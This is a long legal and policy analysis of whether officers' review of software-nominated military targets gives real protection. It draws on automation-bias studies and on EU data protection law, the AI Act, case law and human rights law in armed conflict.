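Sceptics doubt that an officer's review adds much protection, even when the officer takes it seriously. They point out that civilian offices have relied on human reviewers for years, often with poor results. If armed forces adopted the civilian test, a program that governments ought to restrict outright could gain legitimacy from a review that catches few of its mistakes. The main statements of this view concern civilian government, so applying them to targeting requires further argument.

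### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee government software. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from a program's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight described in any of these policies.

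He did not think that giving reviewers authority, understanding and full information would solve the problem. American judges already have the authority to depart from risk scores, which predict how defendants will behave if released, and they often do. They mostly depart from the scores to detain people whom the program would have released, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand a program can make them trust it more, even when it is wrong.

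Reviewers also struggle to weigh all the relevant information. In experiments, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk than to other considerations. A score for how likely a man is to be a fighter could similarly draw an officer's attention away from the family in the same house.

The example closest to targeting is the London police's test of live facial recognition in public places. Officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

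Green also objected to treating frequent disagreement with a program as a sign of real review. Some guidance encourages this by warning that a reviewer who nearly always agrees may be a rubber stamp. But reviewers who disagree at the wrong moments improve nothing. The invented program flags 900 fighters and 990 other men. If officers reject one name in ten at random, the army's records will show 189 refusals, which might persuade an inspector that the review affects outcomes, but more than half of the remaining men will still not be fighters.

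Some oversight rules also contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argued that the score is pointless if it cannot change any decision, but that letting it change decisions raises the concerns the court had tried to settle.

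His last objection would apply even if reviewers were perfect. They could correct a program's mistakes, but a program that violates human rights when it works as intended would still be unjust, and correcting its mistakes would make it harder to argue for a ban. Critics of signature strikes made a similar complaint.

Green would keep human reviewers and ban only some government uses of algorithms. For the rest, an agency would have to justify each program in writing and get public approval before using it. Testing the software would not be enough, because the agency would also have to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the program and that they make better decisions with it. Green would presume that oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does.

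He does not apply the scheme to targeting, but it would probably rule out using software to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. He would leave decisions entirely to people if they need a lot of discretion and the program is untrustworthy, and he does not consider a program trustworthy if it is hidden from public scrutiny. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage needs discretion, and armies keep their targeting software secret. An army could fairly answer that a classified evaluation can be as rigorous as a public one. It could also answer that the software only identifies the target and leaves the weighing to a commander, but that answer is weaker if the software's score changes what the commander pays attention to.

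### The nearest person takes the blame

A token reviewer may also be useful to the system's designers. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the public blames the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent, while the technology's reputation is preserved. She named the problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one of the tanks, and managers had known for weeks about problems with a pipe whose repair set off the accident.

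In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a junior pilot had raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The manufacturer also already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

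An officer who approves target nominations could be in a similar position. A commander may have set the daily number of targets and an engineer the threshold for a match, but the officer's name is on the approval. The civilian test could make this worse if investigators used it mainly to ask whether the officer had been careful enough. It could also help, because the force itself would fail the test if it gave the officer no time or information.

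Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she does not claim that every automated system works this way. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the cases became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see it. Wrongful strikes also tend to come to light slowly. The Pentagon punished nobody after the 2021 Kabul strike, so in war it may be more common for nobody to take the blame.

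### What happens when the advice is biased

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the largest experiments on professional reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose good performers.

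A group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had, and warned those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair program than the biased generic program. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair program showed no such preference, while those who used the generic program favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

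Even when the program graded one applicant well above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore described the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias.

This may be the most worrying result for targeting. The reviewers were experienced, were paid to choose well, had been warned, and often overruled the program, yet its bias still changed which group did better. An armed force could cite a similar record of disagreement as proof that its officers exercise independent judgement. The comparison is limited because the participants saw only a short table about each applicant and could not look for more evidence.

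A hiring experiment in the United States found much stronger deference. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes how 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models, some of which preferred candidates of a particular race. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates without biased advice, but favoured the same group as a biased model up to 90% of the time. The title of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, makes this maximum sound like the usual rate.

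The gap between 55% and 90% suggests that the tendency to defer is not a fixed human trait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, finds that this tendency appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A targeting screen that requires one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse would put the same pressure on an officer to approve.

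### Experiments on military judgement

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the same problem in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed most of them a recommendation that might be right or wrong and let them change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI program or a human analyst, and the descriptions varied in how well tested the program was or how well trained the analyst was.

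In one survey, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short training course could therefore leave an officer more trusting of AI than no course would, although the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through training.

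The participants were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. People in both groups could change their answer after seeing advice from a decision-support system, and the researchers counted a switch to wrong advice as automation bias. The rate was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets.

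This is encouraging for armies, but the evidence is limited. The cadets' figure rests on only 20 cases, and cadets may not perform like staff officers at the end of a long shift. The measure leaves out anyone whose first answer matched the wrong advice. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, where a person misses something because the system did not flag it. In targeting, a reviewer might miss a school next to the building that the program has marked.

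### Reviewers who corrected the machine

Some reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect use a program that scores each family's risk. For a time, a technical fault made it display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This was probably because they could compare the score with the caller's account. Green acknowledges this evidence but thinks most studies suggest the opposite.

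Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no general automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the earlier experiments, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently drawn attention to discriminatory algorithms. Equal trust in an algorithm and an expert does not show that participants were good at spotting mistakes, since they could have been wrong to trust either.

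*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reviews earlier research on when people rely too much on machines. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make overreliance worse, and having to answer to others seems to reduce it. Targeting decisions are often complex and made under time pressure, and an officer whose approvals stay classified answers to fewer people than an elected judge does.

### Better conditions or less reliance on review

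Supporters of the civilian test can reply that poor review is a reason to improve the reviewers' conditions rather than abandon review. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) wants organisations to set qualifications and performance standards for reviewers and to keep assessing whether the reviewers' control works. Otherwise, she warns, organisations may engage in "compliance washing", putting formal compliance ahead of protecting people.

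Current law does little to require this. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias falls on the companies that build the systems, although the causes also lie in the organisations that use them. A military supplier could meet a similar duty by putting a warning on the screen, even if a commander's quota left reviewers no time to act on it.

Researchers have found some changes that improve human review. People use a program's advice better if they record their own view before seeing it, according to experiments that Green cites. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explanations in simulated parole decisions, which counts against Green's pessimism about explanations. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an official summary of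 the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends showing reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. An army could immediately have reviewers record their own view first, though this would slow decisions somewhat. It could not easily show them data on their performance, because it often never learns whether a strike hit the right person.

Green accepts that better design may help, but says how much it would help is an open empirical question. His main doubt is about the task itself. Agencies buy a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

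A trial could settle part of this dispute. An army could give officers a mix of past nominations that investigators had since found to be right or wrong, have them review the list at a normal working pace, and count how many wrong and right names they removed. If the officers removed half of the 990 wrongly flagged men and a tenth of the 900 fighters, the share of wrong names would fall from 52% to 38%. The review would spare 495 wrongly flagged men, but a careful commander would still not treat the remaining list as verified.

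Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and later drifted back, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An army would therefore have to repeat its trial once the software had become routine.

If officers working under the best conditions an army can realistically provide were no better than chance at removing wrong names, the sceptics would be right that the review protects nobody. Supporters of the civilian test would have the stronger case on accuracy if the officers removed most of the wrong names. Neither result would address Green's objection that good review can legitimise a program nobody should use, or the argument that dignity requires a human decision even if it is no more accurate.

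The four views differ on five questions: whether data protection or human rights law binds armed forces or only offers them a model; who makes the decision when one unit scores a person and another strikes; whether reviewers can still check each case carefully when software flags thousands of people; whether a person marked as a target, or their family afterwards, can contest the marking; and what an armed force would have to show to pass the civilian test.

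## Do the EU rules reach military and national security bodies?

Neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act covers an army choosing whom to attack. But whether these laws apply depends mostly on what an organisation is doing, so a defence ministry may be exempt when it fights and still have to comply when it recruits. The laws also cover much of the work of police forces, border agencies and companies that supply armies, and some of these organisations must already have people check automated matches.

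### Where the GDPR stops

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it. Under Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(2) of the GDPR therefore excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and Recital 16 gives national security as an example. This exclusion covers an army on a national operation. Article 2(2) also excludes member states' processing of personal data under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which includes defence, so an army taking part in an EU mission is excluded too.

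EU institutions and agencies have a separate data protection law, Regulation 2018/1725, which includes a close copy of Article 22 of the GDPR. But it does not apply to the EU's military and civilian missions abroad. Article 39 of the Treaty on European Union tells the Council to adopt special data protection rules for member states' foreign and security activities, under the control of independent authorities, and in 2018 the EU legislature left open the possibility of further rules for missions. A person whom a mission's software flags seems to have no general EU right against automated decisions.

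The Court of Justice does not treat everything soldiers do as national security. In 2021 it ruled on a Slovenian non-commissioned officer's claim for overtime pay for guard duty. It held that EU working time rules can cover a soldier's ordinary duties, but not actual military operations or operational training. The case did not concern personal data, but by the same reasoning an army that lets software reject recruits probably has to comply with Article 22.

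A state can still limit Article 22 where the GDPR applies. Article 23 allows national laws to restrict data subjects' rights for national security or defence, provided that the restriction respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate. A government that wanted to exempt army recruitment from Article 22 would have to pass such a law and might have to defend it in court. It would not need such a law for target selection, because the GDPR does not apply there.

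### When the state relies on companies

In October 2020 the Court of Justice considered how far governments could avoid EU privacy law by invoking national security. British law allowed ministers to order phone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk traffic and location data, which show whom people contacted, when and from where. When Privacy International challenged the practice, the British government relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty.

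The Court held that EU rules on the privacy of electronic communications applied because the law required companies to process the data. It reasoned that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". It then ruled that EU law did not allow states to demand the data generally and indiscriminately.

On the same day, the Court decided a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. French law allowed the state to require companies to run automated checks on their customers' data for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only while the state faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable, and only if a court or independent body could review the requirement. Because such checks always produce some errors, someone had to re-examine each positive result individually, by non-automated means, before the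 authorities took any measure that harmed the person concerned.

This is probably the closest EU law has come to requiring real human review in national security work. It is stricter than Article 22 in one respect, because a law cannot authorise the authorities to act first and offer a review later.

The judgments do not cover a state that intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies. The Court left that to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, except where the EU's rules for police apply. The judgments therefore apply when a state orders a phone company to search its records, but not when an army picks up a suspect's calls with its own antennas. This distinction makes sense as a limit on the EU's powers, but it is a poor guide to when someone needs protection, because a person flagged by the search faces the same danger either way.

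### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision in *Article 2*). An American program could therefore send names to a headquarters in Germany for purely military use without coming under the Act.

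Recital 24 gives two reasons for the military exclusion. The first is the division of powers in Article 4(2) of the Treaty. The second is that public international law governs defence policy and is therefore the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. Those who think the law of war already sets the test can fairly cite the second reason as the EU legislature's view. But the recital does not state that international law contains a rule on nominal sign-off, and the division of powers would have justified the exclusion even without one.

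The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Act covers a system that a company offers for both excluded and other purposes. In the Commission's example, a company that offers facial recognition for purposes including law enforcement and national security has to meet the Act's requirements for the product, including those on human oversight where the Act classes the system as high-risk. An intelligence agency can still use that product for national security without complying with the Act's duties for users.

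An army could therefore buy software that the Act required the company to design for effective human oversight, and be free to ignore the oversight features. The company could also avoid the requirements by making a version solely for armed forces, perhaps without those features.

Military software falls under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. The Commission mentions civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security uses. If an army lent its nomination software to the police after a bombing, the police would have to check that it complied with the Act before using it.

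This partly answers a question from ECNL (2022), a legal centre that supports civil society groups, which asked whether the exclusion for "military purposes" in an early draft would extend to peace-keeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. The final wording adds defence and national security, so it probably covers most of those tasks. The Act would probably still apply to a peace-keeping force that used the same software to decide who received food aid, since that is a humanitarian purpose.

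The AI Act treats contractors differently from how the case law treats phone companies. The Commission says the Act's national security exclusion covers a private operator that an intelligence agency asks to identify people by real-time facial recognition. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the abstract of a blog post, says the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling might bring the Act back into line.

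That may overstate the conflict. The Court was deciding what existing privacy laws covered, and the legislature can generally choose to regulate less than the Treaty permits. The GDPR has no exclusion worded like the AI Act's, so it may still cover the contractor's use of personal data. A contractor who acts only on an army's instructions has a better argument that the activity belongs to the state and is also outside the GDPR.

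Human rights groups worry that police might use the national security exclusion to get round the Act's bans, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*. The Commission answers that the Act applies whenever police use AI to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and that it also covers the EU's police agency Europol and its border agency Frontex. The line between policing and national security is hard to draw for terrorism, because police investigate it as a crime and the Court of Justice gives it as an example of a threat to national security.

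Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. A police force therefore probably could not use a program that marked a man as a future bomber only because his contacts and movements resembled those of known bombers. The Act does not cover military uses, so it would not stop the same country's army from using that program to nominate him for attack.

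### How police and border agencies must review matches

A separate EU law of 2016, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs data protection in police work. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but must then provide safeguards that include the right to obtain human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, the directive does not allow such decisions on the basis of consent or contract. Profiling that results in discrimination based on special categories of data is always unlawful.

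Like the GDPR, the directive excludes national security, and so does not cover combat. It is still a closer model for an army than the GDPR's Article 22, because legislators wrote it for officials who carry weapons and often cannot warn the people they investigate. Its weakness is that it depends on legislatures, which can authorise an automated decision and offer only a review on request.

The Court of Justice was much more specific in its 2022 judgment on passenger data, case C-817/19. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged Belgium's law implementing an EU directive on airline passengers. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit. To find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, the unit automatically compares the data with police databases and with criteria fixed in advance. The directive requires its staff to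 review every match individually, by non-automated means, before passing it on.

The Court noted that, after such reviews in 2018 and 2019, at least five of every six people whom the system had flagged turned out to be wrong matches. It did not conclude that the system was unlawful. It relied partly on the individual review to keep the interference with passengers' rights within bounds, and set out what the review needed:

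- **Staff:** the unit must have the people and resources to carry out the reviews.
- **Criteria:** states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime. The review must also catch discriminatory results.
- **Records:** the unit must document its processing so that supervisors can check whether it was lawful.
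- **Effect:** where the review and the automated result differ, authorities must give preference to the review.

This is more detailed than the European guidance on Article 22, and it comes from a court. The requirement for clear criteria also addresses the objection Portugal's data protection authority had raised about the teachers and the exam software.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention. It reasoned in part that if nobody could understand why such a program had flagged a passenger, the individual review could be pointless. The same objection would apply to a commander who proposed targets based on an obscure pattern in phone records. Under the passenger rules, adding a reviewer would not have been enough to overcome that objection.

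The five-in-six figure is some evidence against the sceptics, because staff discarded many wrong matches, but it does not measure how many they missed. Many passenger matches are also easy to check, for instance when a traveller shares a name with a suspect but has a different date of birth. That check does not work for a suspected fighter who lives under an assumed name. Delay also matters less at an airport, where a reviewer usually has at least until the plane lands.

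Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing camera images of their faces with a database. Once the Act's duties for these systems begin to apply, users may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

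Separate verification addresses the weakness of Uber's two-person rule. However, states may drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if their law considers it disproportionate, and these are the settings within the Act's scope where a wrong match does the most harm. An army could easily adopt the two-person check for a planned strike, though two reviewers looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

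### Rules that include defence

A Council of Europe treaty comes closer to covering armies. Convention 108, of 1981, was the first binding international treaty on data protection, but it gave no right against automated decisions. The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) would add one. A person would have the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects him or her and is based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A law could authorise such decisions if it contained suitable safeguards.

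The modernised treaty, Convention 108+, applies to public and private bodies and has no general exclusion for defence. A state may limit the right for national security or defence, but only by a law that respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. It may also exempt its security and defence bodies from some of the data protection authority's powers if national law subjects them to independent and effective review.

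Even under these exceptions, controllers must, before they begin processing, examine how it is likely to affect people's rights and design it to keep the risk as low as possible. States may adapt these duties to the nature and purpose of the processing, but the article on exceptions does not list them among the provisions that states can set aside for defence. An army could lawfully refuse to hear a suspect's views and still have to assess its targeting software in advance. The duty to assess suits targeting better than the individual right, which depends on hearing the person.

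Convention 108+ is not yet in force. It needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova's in May was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The treaty log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists no further ratifications by late November. France, Germany and Italy have ratified, while the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway have only signed. The Dutch Treaty Database also records Norway's declaration that it applies the protocol provisionally from February 2019. Even once in force, the treaty would cover only processing within a state's jurisdiction, and lawyers could dispute whether that included a battlefield abroad.

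The United Kingdom has gone further in its domestic law. Part 4 of its Data Protection Act 2018, which draws on the modernised convention, governs the intelligence services MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. As enacted, section 96 prohibited the services from relying solely on automated processing to make a decision that significantly affects a person, with exceptions for consent, certain contracts and decisions that the law requires or authorises. If a service relied on the last exception, it had to tell the person, who then had a month to ask for a new decision.

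The Act lifts these rights where national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence of the need, though a person directly affected may appeal to a tribunal. A service will rarely have trouble justifying secrecy, but it would find it harder to explain why national security required it to skip the review itself, unless there was no time for one. An exemption that depends on need treats secrecy and skipping the review as separate questions, whereas under a blanket exclusion neither has to be justified.

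The British armed forces are formally in a similar position. The UK GDPR covers defence and other activities that used to fall outside EU law, but the 2018 Act sets aside data subjects' rights where defence purposes require it. The 2025 reform also removed the general restriction on solely automated decisions from the UK GDPR, so people have less protection in practice than these rules suggest.

The Council of Europe took the opposite course on defence in its newer AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. States also need not apply it to the protection of national security interests, although they must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

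Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the AI convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU ratified in May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Bosnia and Herzegovina followed in October. These appear to be the only two so far. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which has its own military exclusion. A company that makes targeting software only for armies therefore has no new duties under the convention.

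### An army and its supplier

Suppose a company in an EU country collects location data from phone apps, builds a program that scores people by their movements, and sells the program to the army and the police. The GDPR governs the company's collection and sale of the data, so the company needs a legal ground for both and must answer to a data protection authority. Because the police are also customers, the AI Act governs the program as a product. If the scores predicted crime solely by profiling, the company could not lawfully sell it for police use.

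Once the army takes over the program and runs it on its own data in a war, these laws no longer govern what its officers do with the names. No EU law requires an officer to open the file, and a data protection authority has no power to ask how long he looked at it. The law of war, his own country's law and any applicable human rights law bind him directly. A state could add a review standard to its military law without any change to the EU treaties.

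The best European model for such a standard is probably the passenger-data judgment. Unlike Article 22, its review rule was made for a state searching for dangerous people who do not know it has marked them. Reviewers must do their checks before anyone acts, follow written criteria and keep proper records, but they do not need to contact the person first. An army could reasonably ask for shorter checks when an attack is imminent. It would find it harder to justify giving a man a less careful review than an airline passenger when its staff have spent weeks working through the list he is on.

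## Does human rights law protect people from automated decisions in armed conflict?

Human rights treaties have no general exclusion for defence, unlike the GDPR and the EU's AI Act. The two most relevant treaties are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 member states, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe. Both protect life and privacy.

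Neither treaty mentions automated decisions, and no human rights treaty now in force appears to give people under attack a right like the one in Article 22. The closest text, the modernised Convention 108, is not yet in force. Any protection must therefore come from older, more general rights, above all the right to life.

### Whether human rights apply in war

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary" killing. The European Convention on Human Rights looks stricter, because Article 2 permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. The law of war allows a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy, which serves none of these purposes.

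When human rights law and the law of armed conflict differ, lawyers often apply the principle of *lex specialis*, which means that the more specific rule prevails over the more general one. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, used it in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, the judges said that the right not to be killed arbitrarily "applies also in hostilities", but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.

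Under this approach, human rights law adds nothing to the test for a lawful attack. An officer's hasty approval would breach the Covenant only if it also breached the duty to verify the target or another rule of war.

The ICJ later relied less on the *lex specialis* principle. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, it rejected Israel's argument that its human rights treaties did not apply there. It said that some rights belong only to the law of war, some only to human rights law and some to both. In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's conduct in the Congo, it took both bodies of law into account without mentioning the principle.

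The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), holding that the law of war helps it interpret the Convention's guarantees but never excludes them completely. The Court accepted that the two might conflict irreconcilably if the state had not first derogated, or formally suspended some of its obligations. Russia's attacks also broke the law of war, so the judgment is a poor guide to a strike that the law of war permits.

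Twenty-six European governments intervened in the case and defended the *lex specialis* principle. But they also told the Court that a state accused of an unlawful killing cannot merely assert that it followed the law of war. Its compliance would have to be established, including whether it took the necessary precautions. If a program nominated the target, this would require evidence of what somebody checked, beyond a signature.

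The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, took a position between the two courts in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*, which is influential but not binding. The Committee considers lethal force that complies with the law of war to be "in general, not arbitrary". It also understands arbitrariness to include injustice, unpredictability and a lack of due process.

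The words "in general" could allow a lawyer to argue that killing a man because of a score nobody can explain is arbitrary even if he turns out to be a fighter. Governments that follow the 1996 opinion would reject this argument, and the Committee does not discuss software that recommends targets. Even Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, uses distinction and proportionality to judge whether a killing in armed conflict is arbitrary.

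### People outside a state's territory

The European Convention protects everyone within a state's "jurisdiction". This normally means people on its territory, but it can include people abroad if the state has enough control over them or over the place where they are.

In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case about a NATO air strike on a television station in Belgrade, because bombing people did not by itself bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction. Ten years later, in *Al-Skeini*, it held that Britain did have jurisdiction over civilians whom British soldiers had killed in Basra, because Britain was an occupying power in Iraq and had taken responsibility for security there.

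In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (January 2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people its forces attacked during the fighting in the five-day war of 2008, because enemy armies struggling for control "in a context of chaos" do not control anyone. The Convention therefore covered prisoners but not people under bombardment. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) notes scholars' warnings that the ruling could shield battlefield violence from human rights oversight when people most need it.

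The Court changed course in July 2025. It described Russia's attacks on Ukraine as "extensive, strategically planned" and "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". It held that Russia had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people affected by planning and carrying out the attacks to take territory. Those people came within Russia's jurisdiction until 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the Convention.

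This reasoning helps someone whom software has marked for attack, because there is little chaos in staff compiling a target list over several weeks. But the Court also relied on Russia's aim of seizing land. A state that strikes members of an armed group in a distant country without seeking territory there could argue that the Belgrade decision still applies.

A claimant might respond by citing *Carter v. Russia* (2021), about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko in London. The Court found that Russia had jurisdiction because the killers had physical power over his life at close range. A drone crew chooses its victim just as deliberately, but from much further away.

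The UN Human Rights Committee reads the Covenant more broadly, as protecting people abroad when a state's military activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". That would cover practically everyone an army nominates for attack. The United States has long rejected this reading, arguing that the phrase "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction" in the Covenant requires a person to meet both conditions.

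Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom also resisted a wide reading of the Convention in a case about Germany's 2009 air strike near Kunduz (Rešlová, *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*). They feared that the Convention might come to apply everywhere and that states would become less willing to join military operations abroad. Germany argued that a narrower reading would leave no gap in accountability, because the law of war would still bind its forces.

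The governments have a good point about rights that only a functioning state can secure, such as schooling or fair trials, but a weaker one about the ban on arbitrary killing. An army can control whom its own officers approve for attack in a foreign town without controlling the town itself.

### Drone strikes through Ramstein

A state may also help another state carry out strikes. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed relatives of the bin Ali Jaber family. According to *No responsibility, no consequences*, by ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation that took the family's side, the United States cannot steer its drones over Yemen in real time without data that pass through its air base at Ramstein in Germany. The family sued the German government in 2014 to stop this use of the base.

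In 2019 a court in Münster partly agreed. It ordered the government to take appropriate measures to ensure that the United States used Ramstein for such strikes only in line with international law, according to German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the family's complaint on 15 July 2025.

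The constitutional judges still accepted that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war in matters that reach beyond its borders. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), a note in a German law journal, quotes them as saying that this mandate can become a concrete duty to protect particular people. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) reports that such a duty requires both a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law.

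The family's case failed because the judges saw no such danger. The judges could not establish that the United States had applied "unjustifiable criteria", according to StratPost's *German court rejects Yemeni complaint against U.S. air base supporting drone attacks*. The German government also has wide leeway in foreign policy (DW's *US drone war* (2025)).

The requirement of a systematic violation might be easier to meet if software nominated the targets, since one badly chosen threshold affects every name. But a family in Yemen has no way to find out the threshold. The UN Committee's test is less demanding. It wants states to ensure that activities on their territory are consistent with the right to life if those activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on lives abroad. That could include hosting the servers on which an ally runs its targeting program.

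### What the right to life would require of a nomination

Where the right to life applies, it does not give a person the right to a human decision, but some of its requirements are relevant to how an army uses a program.

According to the UN Human Rights Committee, states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify fighters. The Committee also regards any killing based on discrimination as arbitrary. If a program treated a man's religion or ethnicity as evidence that he belonged to an armed group, a strike on him might violate his right to life even if an officer had approved it. The Committee is stricter about autonomous weapons, and opposes putting them into operation unless their use has been established to conform with the right to life.

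The European Court of Human Rights has long reviewed how lethal operations are planned as well as the conduct of those who carry them out. In *McCann v. the United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot three IRA members in Gibraltar because they believed that the suspects were about to detonate a car bomb. The Court accepted that this belief was honest, although the car contained no bomb, but it found that the planning of the operation had violated the right to life. The authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had passed uncertain assessments to the soldiers as if they were facts.

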